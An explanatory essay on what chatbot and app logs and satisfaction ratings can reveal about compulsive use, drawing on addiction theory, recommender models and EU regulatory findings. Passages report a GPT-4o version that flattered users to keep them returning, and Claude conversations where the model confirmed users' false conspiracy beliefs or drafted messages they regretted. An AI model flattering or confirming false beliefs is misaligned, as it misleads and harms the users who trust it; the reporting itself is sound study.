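# When users return more often but report less satisfaction: what chatbot and app logs can show

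## Wanting, liking and the data an app keeps

In addiction research, "wanting without liking" means wanting something more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. Psychologists developed the idea by studying drug use, but app and chatbot records might show something similar. For example, an imaginary chatbot user named Ruth starts about 10 sessions (continuous visits) a week in January, and when she answers the app's rating prompt, she rates her enjoyment 7 out of 10 on average. By April she starts 25 sessions a week and her average rating is 5.

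Ruth may be returning two and a half times as often to an app she rates lower because a new job requires it, or because she feels an urge to use it that has little to do with enjoyment. Her return frequency comes from session counts in telemetry, the record a service keeps of what users do, while her scores measure reported satisfaction. The two diverge when return frequency rises and reported satisfaction stays flat or falls. A provider might hope to use that divergence to spot problematic use, meaning use that a person says harms their life and is hard to control (it is not a clinical diagnosis). Whether that hope is reasonable depends first on a psychological question, how the two measures relate to wanting and liking.

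### Incentive-sensitization theory

Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, proposed incentive-sensitization theory as an alternative to the usual explanation of addiction. For much of the twentieth century, that explanation was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. But nicotine gives no great pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people who have finished detoxification often relapse months later, after withdrawal has ended.

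Reward can be divided into wanting and liking. Wanting is the motivational pull towards something, and it can be strong even when the thing gives little pleasure. Liking is the pleasure of having or doing it. In ordinary speech the two words mean nearly the same thing, and people usually like what they want.

Wanting and liking come from different brain systems. Wanting depends largely on dopamine systems that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the striatum. These systems assign "incentive salience" to cues, such as the sight of a syringe, that have regularly accompanied a reward. A cue with incentive salience grabs attention and sets off an urge. The urges come in pulses lasting seconds or minutes, and stress or excitement strengthens them.

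The brain systems that produce pleasure are smaller and more fragile than those that produce wanting. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes "hedonic hotspots", patches of tissue where opioids and endocannabinoids (the brain's own heroin-like and marijuana-like chemicals) intensify liking. The hotspot in a rat's nucleus accumbens measures about a cubic millimetre, a tenth of the whole structure. The rest can generate intense wanting but cannot enhance liking, and dopamine does not enhance liking even inside the hotspots.

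In sensitization, repeated, spaced doses of an addictive drug make the dopamine systems of susceptible people react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and the change persists for months or years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, their urge to take the drug grows even though they like it no more than before. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, note that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and they think most drug users may never become sensitized.

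The first evidence that wanting is separate from liking came from an experiment meant to show that dopamine produces pleasure. Robinson and Berridge, like nearly everyone else in the field in the late 1980s, assumed that it did. They measured pleasure by watching rats' faces, because rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, yet they licked their lips as usual when an experimenter infused a sweet solution into their mouths. The licking was not a fixed reflex, since rats with the same dopamine loss gaped at the sweet taste after training that paired it with illness.

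The rats in that experiment kept the liking but lost the wanting, which is the opposite of Ruth's pattern. In a follow-up experiment matching her pattern, electrical stimulation that raised dopamine made rats eat about four times as much, with no increase in their pleasure reactions to the food.

The best human evidence comes from a ten-year study by King and colleagues (2021), *Subjective Responses to Alcohol*. They gave 190 young adult drinkers a fixed dose of alcohol in one laboratory session and a placebo in another, then repeated both sessions five and ten years later. At intervals over the three hours after drinking, participants answered two questions by marking a 100-millimetre line: "do you LIKE the effect you are feeling now?" and "would you like MORE of what you consumed, right now?" The researchers subtracted the placebo ratings from the alcohol ratings.

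After ten years, 39 of the participants met the criteria for alcohol use disorder. Their wanting scores had risen relative to everyone else's from one round of testing to the next. On average, they had liked alcohol more than the others from the start. Their liking scores also rose, but the estimated increase was about half as large and not statistically significant. King and colleagues describe liking as high and stable and take the result as support for the theory. A more cautious reading is that wanting clearly grew, while liking grew less or stayed the same.

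All of this concerns drugs, which Ruth is not taking. Robinson and Berridge built the theory for drug addiction alone, but they now believe that some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without any drug, mainly because brain scans of such people show heightened reactions to the relevant cues. More direct evidence comes from Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of patients on medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. So people can develop this kind of wanting for a behaviour, but this doesn't show that an app can create it in someone whose dopamine system hasn't been altered by medicine. *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2021) and *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures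 of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues) report conflicting results from direct tests on social media.

### Habit and considered desire

Ruth might also open the app out of habit, without feeling any urge. A habit is an action that a familiar context triggers, however much or little the person currently values the outcome. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. Guthrie had always smoked after eating, and nothing in the story suggests that he craved the cigarette.

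Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The pull of the past*, showed the same thing with popcorn. They gave cinema-goers a box of either fresh or seven-day-old popcorn, showed them 15 minutes of trailers, and weighed what was left. Everyone liked the stale popcorn less, including people who always ate popcorn at the cinema. Yet those habitual eaters ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, with no statistically significant difference. People with weak habits ate 30 percentage points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a meeting room with music videos, even people with strong habits ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn. In a second experiment, back in a cinema, having people eat with their non-dominant hand also disrupted the habit.

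The popcorn study is a form of devaluation test, in which researchers make a reward worse and check whether people seek it less. If people don't cut back, researchers often classify the behavior as a habit. Robinson and Berridge object that this defines habit only by what it lacks. Someone with a strong enough sensitized urge would also carry on after the reward got worse, so the test alone can't distinguish a habit from excessive wanting.

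A second difficulty is that the person may not value the reward any less. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) looked at laboratory studies in which volunteers ate one food until they were full, then kept pressing a key to earn more of it. Earlier researchers attributed the continued pressing to habit, but some volunteers may have wanted the food for later. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, far fewer participants kept responding habitually.

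A better way to tell wanting from habit is to see what a person does when they can't get something the usual way. People with addictions find money, locate a seller and negotiate, often solving a new problem each day, which a fixed response to a fixed cue couldn't do. If Ruth's phone dies and she borrows a laptop to get back to the chatbot, that looks like wanting, whereas opening the app whenever she puts the kettle on and forgetting about it for a week on holiday looks like habit. Plenty of real use will fall somewhere between. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of habit in alcoholism, places any given response on a continuum from habitual to goal-directed.

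Considered desire, meaning what a person would endorse on reflection, is also distinct. Berridge and Robinson draw a similar distinction, writing "wanting" in quotation marks for the pull triggered by cues and without them for ordinary desire with a goal in view. Their example is a recovering addict who sincerely desires to stay off drugs but relapses when a cue triggers a stronger pull to take them.

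Considered desire can also differ from liking. Ruth could enjoy every conversation and still think, at the end of the month, that she should have spent the evenings with her sister. Or she could find the sessions tedious but endorse all of them because she is using the chatbot to study for an exam. A regret report, which is a user's later statement that they wish they had used a service less or not at all, is therefore direct evidence about considered desire and only indirect evidence about liking.

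### Two predictions, and what a log can show of them

Applied to an app, the theory predicts that when a user becomes sensitized, wanting rises with repeated use while liking stays level or falls. If session counts followed wanting and ratings followed liking, that user's record would show session counts rising while ratings stayed level or fell.

The second prediction requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking, though readers often take it to mean that liking must fall. The 1993 paper included a graph in which liking fell as wanting rose, and critics later attacked the theory on the ground that drug pleasure often doesn't decline. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding. They say they drew the decline to accommodate colleagues who believed in tolerance to pleasure. Ruth's record would have fitted the theory just as well if her rating had stayed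 at 7 while her sessions went from 10 to 25. The fall to 5 looks most worrying, but sensitization doesn't explain it, so it must have another cause, such as tolerance, boredom or a worse product.

Both predictions are also within-person: they compare a user with the same user at an earlier date. Comparing heavy users with light ones can mislead. In the alcohol study, the people who developed the disorder liked alcohol more than the others did, so a single round of testing would have shown heavy drinking alongside high enjoyment, with no sign of a problem. Only the repeated tests showed that wanting grew relative to liking.

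The larger difficulty is that telemetry records behaviour, not wanting. For each of Ruth's 25 sessions, the log contains only when she opened the app and when she stopped. The entry would be the same whether she opened it because of an urge, a habit, a deliberate decision or an instruction from her manager.

A rating records a user's answer to a question, which may not match how much she likes the app. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge warned that people have little direct access to their own psychological processes and may mistake a change in wanting for a change in pleasure, reasoning along the lines of "If I don't want it, then I must not like it". App users could make the opposite mistake. Someone who notices herself opening an app all day might conclude that she must enjoy it and rate it highly, which would hide the gap between wanting and liking that the provider was looking for.

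Still, people can sometimes distinguish wanting from liking in self-reports. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that produces surges of dopamine, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Dopamine surges from amphetamine or L-DOPA go with higher ratings of wanting more of the drug but correlate poorly with ratings of liking it. It probably helps that the experimenters asked about wanting and liking separately and close to the experience, while an app that asks for a single star rating does neither.

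Behaviour can also show that people want something they would deny wanting. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. The dose was too weak for them to feel. They reported that both buttons delivered placebo and often insisted that they were pressing the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The researchers could infer wanting because they could compare presses on the two buttons. Ruth's log has no such comparison, and its count of 25 sessions doesn't separate urges from habits and errands.

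## What visit logs record, and three ways of reading frequent return

Ruth's 25 sessions a week depend on somebody's decision about what counts as a session. Suppose her log shows nine openings on one day in April:

| Opened | Left | Time away beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02:00 | 08:03:00 | overnight |
| 08:03:40 | 08:06:00 | 40 seconds |
| 08:20:00 | 08:21:00 | 14 minutes |
| 12:30:00 | 12:41:00 | 4 hours 9 minutes |
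| 12:43:00 | 12:50:00 | 2 minutes |
| 18:05:00 | 18:06:00 | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| 18:10:00 | 18:20:00 | 4 minutes |
| 23:15:00 | 23:30:00 | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| 23:52:00 | 23:58:00 | 22 minutes |

### From openings to sessions

An analyst groups openings into sessions by choosing a minimum gap between them. If Ruth returns before that much time has passed, the two visits count as one session. One large Facebook study used a 60-second gap, which would give Ruth eight sessions on this day. A five-minute gap would give her six, and a 30-minute gap, a common default in web analytics, would give her four. If every day were like this one, she would have 56 sessions a week under the 60-second rule and 28 under the 30-minute rule.

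No gap is correct, because a short one treats a glance at another app as a departure and a long one joins visits that Ruth would remember as separate decisions. Even if a within-person comparison uses the same rule in January and April, the rule can create a trend. Suppose that in January Ruth has a 20-minute conversation with the chatbot on the sofa, and in April she has the same conversation while cooking, leaving the app five times for two minutes each. The 60-second rule counts one session in January and six in April, while the 30-minute rule counts one in both months. A provider that finds a rise under one rule should at least check whether it also appears under another.

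Some chatbot logs record when messages are sent but not how long the chat is on screen. If Ruth spends three minutes reading a long answer without sending a message, a 60-second inactivity rule ends her session while she is still reading.

### Other measures of return

One measure that needs no gap is the number of distinct hours of the day with a visit, which is four for Ruth. Nine openings in a single lunch hour would score one, while nine spread across the day could score nine, so the measure shows how widely her use is spread over the day, and bursts have little effect on it.

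Time between visits is hard to summarise with a single figure. Ruth was away eight times between her first and last visits, for a median of 18 minutes and a mean of nearly two hours. Only the full distribution shows that she came back either within 22 minutes or after more than four hours.

To measure late-night visits, the analyst has to choose which hours to include. Ruth opened the app twice between 23:00 and 05:00, which was 22% of her openings. That share could rise because she is using the chatbot more at night or because she has stopped using it at lunch, so the count matters too. The analyst also needs to know her local time, and would need to choose different hours for a nurse who works night shifts.

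Analysts can also separate visits prompted by a notification from unprompted ones. The simplest method counts a visit as prompted if it began with a tap on the notification. That misses visits where a user sees an alert, ignores it and opens the app from its icon a minute later. Counting every visit that starts within a few minutes of an alert catches those, along with some coincidences. A prompted visit may reflect wanting as much as an unprompted one, because a notification is a cue and cues can trigger urges. An unprompted visit may also have had a cue that the log can't record, such as putting the kettle on. Experiments that switch notifications off give a better estimate of how many visits the alerts cause.

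Quick re-opening means coming back soon after leaving, say within five minutes, which Ruth did three times. Of these measures, it probably comes closest to the popular picture of compulsive checking, but Ruth may simply have pasted an answer into an email and come back for the next paragraph. It is also the measure that is lost when visits are grouped into sessions, because a 30-minute cutoff merges every quick return into the visit before it. A provider that stores only session counts can't recover it later.

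*Habits Make Smartphone Use More Pervasive* (Oulasvirta et al., 2012) described a "checking habit", the brief, repeated inspection of changing content that a phone makes quickly available. In a field experiment, quick access to new information encouraged and reinforced checking. Yet interviewees described their repetitive use more as an annoyance than as an addiction. That fits habit better than craving, and it is a reason not to assume that someone who opens an app many times a day feels a strong urge to do so.

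### Return as product success

Technology companies usually treat return as good news. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that some colleagues could not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

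That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It A/B tested a handful of candidates, giving different versions to different groups of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it seemed wrong, because it flattered people and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained about the flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

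OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the measures in the company's A/B tests. OpenAI says it launched the update because the people who tried it seemed to like it, and it now calls that decision wrong. The detail about daily return comes only from the four employees, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account.

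Return and approval rose together with HH, so a provider checking for compulsive use by looking for people who came back more and liked the product less would have found nothing wrong. The warning came from staff who had talked to the model. OpenAI may have recognised part of the problem, since it promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment doesn't measure.

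Return was still a target in October 2025, when, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff about goals that included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the company's attention to return, saying that return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a claim about value to the user, which needs separate support.

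### Return as a sign of compulsion

European regulators have treated frequent opening of an app as a possible warning sign. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, European Commission, 2026). Its main objections were to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also accused TikTok of disregarding important indicators of compulsive use when assessing the risks of its service, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

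This is a narrower claim than "people who open TikTok often are compulsive users". The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users' wellbeing, and the Commission complains that TikTok left relevant evidence out of its assessment. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, point out that the phrase "addictive design" does not appear in the act. They also report that users open TikTok about eight times a day and spend an average of 137 minutes on it. If eight openings is ordinary, a regulator could learn very little from Ruth's nine. High counts might still be informative, but someone would have to establish how high they need to be, and for which users.

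TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge it, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, according to CNN's *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (2026). On 6 November the Commission announced another preliminary finding against TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. This one concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about, say, sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

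Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, describes all of the year's findings against TikTok as preliminary. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. Regulators want TikTok, among other changes, to stop using viewing time to choose what to recommend and to give more weight to the preferences users state explicitly.

### How longer use can mean less benefit

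In theory, viewing time can mislead even a company that isn't greedy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. A platform may make the same mistake when it sees people watch more and serves them more of the same.

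Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person really wants. System 1 is impulsive and simply reaches for the next item. Content is "moreish" to the extent that it makes system 1 reach again. The model describes a session with four quantities:

- $p$, the moreishness, is the chance that an item makes system 1 continue automatically.
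- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

A session has two phases. During the first, system 2 is getting something out of the content. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs the user $W$. Adding the phases gives the expected length $T$ and the expected benefit $S$:

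$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, system 2 foresees this and doesn't open the app at all.

With $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and no moreishness, the user views five items and gains five units of benefit. If the platform raises moreishness to 0.8, the average session grows to nine items but the benefit falls to one. If the platform instead leaves moreishness at zero and finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising $q$ to about 0.89, the session also lasts nine items but the benefit is nine. The platform can't distinguish these two outcomes by session length alone.

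Increasing moreishness further lengthens sessions until they reach ten items, when $p$ is about 0.83 and the benefit is exactly zero. If moreishness increases beyond that point, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". It would baffle the platform's operators, because engagement had been climbing until the user left.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. If each item's value starts at 2 and rises by the same amount as $p$, then as $p$ goes from 0 towards 1, benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when $p$ is about 0.55, then falls. Session length keeps growing to more than 14 items, by which time the benefit has gone. So longer use may be a good sign at lower values of $p$ and a bad sign at higher ones.

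Like wanting, moreishness keeps a person going without any benefit. But the benefit in the model is closer to considered desire than to liking, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness does not cover everything in addiction. Formal models of addiction also represent how past use changes the person. This model does not, so using the chatbot hundreds of times since January would not make it any more tempting to Ruth in April.

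The model also assumes that only system 2 decides whether to open the app, so an impulse can keep Ruth there too long but can't make her return. If that were true, return would be much better evidence of value than session length, because she would come back only when she expected the visit to be worth it.

### Return as a sign of value

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep that advantage while accepting that people also open apps on impulse. The researchers, all at Meta, propose that a platform should learn what is valuable to a user from when the user returns, rather than from likes or watch time. They assume that a session that merely leaves the user wanting more makes another visit more likely for a short while, and that a valuable session does so for much longer.

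They write the visit rate at time $t$ as

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline rate, and the sum runs over the user's past visits, each at a time $t'$. Every past visit adds an impulsive term (subscript 1) and a value term (subscript 2). Each $\alpha$ is the average number of further visits that one visit directly triggers by that route, and each $\beta$ sets how fast that effect fades. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and use the same kind of formula to model earthquakes, where one shock makes others more likely for a time.

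In their simulations Agarwal and colleagues set $\mu = 0.3$, $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, without attaching a unit of time. Take the unit to be a day, and suppose that one visit triggers a quarter of a further visit by each route, so that $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.25$. An hour is 1/24 of a day, so an hour after the visit the impulsive term is $0.25 \times 4 \times e^{-4/24}$, or 0.85. If there were no other recent visits, the rates would be:

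| Visits per day | One hour after | One day after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Impulsive term | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Value term | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.39 | 0.41 |

An hour after the visit, the impulsive term is about three and a half times the value term. The two are equal at about 11 hours, and after a day the value term is five times the impulsive one. On these numbers, somebody who comes back within an hour is probably acting on impulse, if the last visit prompted the return, and somebody who comes back the next day is more likely returning for value. ChatGPT's HH version, whose users tended to come back daily, would have scored well.

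The inference rests entirely on timing. If one user has $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, and another has the same baseline but the two values reversed, both average 0.6 visits a day in the long run, so you can't distinguish them by weekly session counts. The only difference in the log is that the first user's visits come in tighter bunches. The choice of session gap also matters. If the unit of time were an hour instead of a day, about 86% of impulsive returns would come within 30 minutes of the visit that triggered them, and a 30-minute rule would merge most of them into that visit.

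To learn which content has which effect, the platform describes each item by a list of numbers and averages these over a session. It then estimates two sets of weights for the user, one linking content to $\alpha_1$ and the other linking it to $\alpha_2$, by choosing the values that make the observed visit times most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the platform can recover the correct weights from enough data as long as the two effects fade at different speeds.

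They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. It recovered the weights well when the impulsive effect faded four times as fast as the value effect, and badly when the two faded at the same speed. Recommending items by estimated value achieved the highest benefit possible in the simulation. Recommending by value and moreishness combined, which they used to represent ordinary engagement, achieved little more than half of that even when the two conflicted only slightly. These tests are useful for checking that the mathematics works, but they can't show that people behave like the model.

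The amount of data needed is also a problem when studying one person. In the experiment on fading speeds, Agarwal and colleagues gave the algorithm 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. At 25 sessions a week, Ruth would need almost 800 years to produce that many sessions. A rougher estimate would need fewer. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest pooling users who behave alike, but that removes the within-person comparison needed to test for sensitization.

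Two other assumptions fit a chatbot poorly. The proof requires that what a user sees in a session doesn't depend on when they visited before, but a chatbot with memory builds on earlier conversations. The method also assumes a constant baseline, so if Ruth starts using the chatbot every morning for a new job, those visits have to be attributed to something other than a change in her baseline. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the baseline vary over time, which would help with regular patterns such as time of day.

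The most serious problem is the assumption that impulse fades faster than value. If an app could sensitize Ruth as lastingly as drugs sensitize some users, her visit rate would stay high long after any particular session, and the method would attribute the extra visits to the slow value term or to the baseline. The stronger and more lasting her compulsion, the more she would look like a satisfied customer. Agarwal and colleagues say they "do not model long-term addictive behavior". They accept that someone might keep returning without meeting their long-term goals, but they cite evidence that value and long-term retention usually go together, and expect the method to point in the right direction on average. That may well be true across millions of users, but a provider looking for compulsive use needs to find the exceptions.

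A related model shows how users can visit more often while giving lower ratings, even without compulsion. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's visit rate rises when the benefit of the last item, inferred from its rating, exceeds a fixed rate of decay, and falls when it doesn't. The model also includes a limit for waning interest, but under the basic rule, Ruth's visits can keep rising after her ratings drop from 7 to 5, as long as a 5 is still above the break-even point.

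Visit times alone leave much unclear, and one response is to use ratings as well. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each item an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value for each user. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment counts for more in the rating, because rating takes more thought than clicking.

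Suppose a gossip video scores 2 for enrichment and 9 for temptation, and a documentary scores 8 and 3. If enrichment carries 30% of the weight in choosing and temptation carries the rest, a person chooses the video, by 6.9 to 4.5. If enrichment carries 80% of the weight in rating, the same person rates the documentary higher, by 7.0 to 3.4. Anwar and colleagues use this disagreement between choice and rating to estimate temptation. In tests on simulated data and on a public collection of film ratings, their recommender outperformed ones that ignored temptation.

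The model was designed for choices between films or videos and doesn't include a pull that grows with use. It would also have worked poorly on HH, where people preferred the flattering answers and came back for more. If a rating is as impulsive as the choice it is meant to check, comparing the two is uninformative, so what the app asks and when it asks matter a great deal.

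## What satisfaction ratings and regret reports measure

Ruth rated her enjoyment 7 in January and 5 in April. Many real products collect ratings on other questions, such as whether a reply was good or a video was worth the time, and collect them from different people at different moments. The same two-point fall would mean something different if Ruth had been asked whether the chatbot solved her problem.

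### Five ways of asking

Companies and researchers mostly use five instruments:

| Instrument | Typical question | When | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Was this reply good? | Seconds after the reply | Anyone who bothers to press |
| Session rating | How was this visit? | At the end of a visit, or the start of the next | Users who see the prompt and respond |
| Survey about the whole service | How satisfied are you overall? | Occasionally | A sample of current users |
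| Repeated prompts | How do you feel about what you just did? | Several times a day, often for a week | Volunteers in a study |
| Regret report | Do you wish you had used it less, or not at all? | Minutes to months later | Mostly volunteers, and some users who complain |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how social media companies use ratings and surveys. It draws on a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. The paper often doesn't name the company behind a remark, so outsiders can't check the remark.

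Anyone can press a reaction button at any time, so a small group of keen users can supply most of the presses. People who dislike something seem mostly to move on without pressing anything. A 2022 analysis at Facebook found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Surveying a random sample of users avoids part of this problem, if those users answer.

Because surveys reach so few people, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain roughly 4% of the variation. That may be enough to improve a feed for millions of users, but a predicted satisfaction score for a single user such as Ruth would be close to a guess.

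Some platforms ask users about a session when they start the next one. Users who never return don't see the question, and those who return see it just after opening the app, perhaps on an urge.

Users' satisfaction ratings for a whole service barely move when its ranking changes. When Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. The workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes have effects too small for such surveys to detect reliably. One person's satisfaction could still change a lot, but a provider that surveys Ruth twice a year has only two answers a year to detect it.

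Several platforms reported that predictions from at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether predicted survey answers correlate with retention, but there is some about quality scores, which rate the content itself. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users.

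If satisfaction does predict retention, there is more reason to treat return as a sign of value. But if a provider looking for compulsive use keeps only the survey questions that best predict return, it will lose the questions most likely to reveal when users return often despite being less satisfied.

### Enjoyment, helpfulness, value and endorsement

A user who reports being satisfied might mean at least four things: enjoyment, helpfulness, perceived value or endorsement. Suppose Ruth spends half an hour getting the chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord. She doesn't enjoy it, but the letter is good, so she rates the session low on enjoyment and high on helpfulness. Perceived value depends on how the letter compares with the time it took, so she might decide that it was worth half an hour or that she could have written it herself in ten minutes. Endorsement depends on what she wants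 on reflection, and she might prefer not to rely on a chatbot for her letters at all.

Of the four, only enjoyment is liking. A score that mixes all four can stay level while one falls. In a chatbot trial discussed later, enjoyment fell while helpfulness held steady, so a provider that asked only about helpfulness would have missed the change.

Small changes in a question's wording can change which of these meanings an answer has. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply usually doesn't answer a stated question, so it could mean that the reply was correct, funny, flattering or just quick.

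Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts get closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). This concerns types of post, and it doesn't show that any one person's wanting has grown.

### How Claude users rated worrying conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ratings in troubling chatbot conversations. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these.

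The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. No researcher had to read users' raw conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

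Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, a user sought confirmation of a belief, such as that relatives and officials were conspiring against them, and Claude confirmed it. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%.

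The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users gave a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most of these users expressed no regret and continued to voice the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Ratings were well below average when users had adopted a value judgment or taken an action that didn't fit their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me".

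The high and low ratings come from different conversations, so the data don't follow anyone from loving the advice to acting on it and then regretting it. The low ratings also partly reflect how the conversations were selected. The grading model identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, so it picked out conversations with unhappy users. Someone who sent the message and was pleased with the result would probably not have counted.

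The result about false beliefs does not have this problem, and it matters more for a provider. Those users gave high ratings and mostly expressed no regret, so neither ratings nor regret reports would have alerted the provider.

Sharma and colleagues also graded reliance on Claude, which is closer to problematic use. A summary of the severe cases describes people who consulted Claude before almost every action, worried about message limits and kept returning after saying they would act independently. But the researchers compared ratings for the three kinds of disempowerment, not for reliance. Because they examined each conversation in isolation, they also couldn't tell whether a user who gave a thumbs-up was coming back more often than before.

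### Matching regret to phone logs

Researchers have paired people's reports of regret with logs of what they were doing on their phones. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) logged which features 29 Android users opened in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk. For a week they also prompted participants to report regret, then interviewed them.

Regret depended on the feature more than a time limit on a whole app could capture. Cho and colleagues describe three patterns:

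- Feeds and stories from accounts that people follow encouraged habitual checking, and the rewards quickly ran out.
- Recommendations placed near a useful feature, such as Instagram's suggested posts beside its search box, drew people away from what they had come to do.
- Streams of short recommended videos kept people watching "just a bit more".

The checking pattern looks most like Ruth's, with frequent returns for little reward. The video pattern resembles the "moreish" content in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. It would make sessions longer but not necessarily more frequent, so a provider that counts only sessions would miss one of the main ways users come to regret their use.

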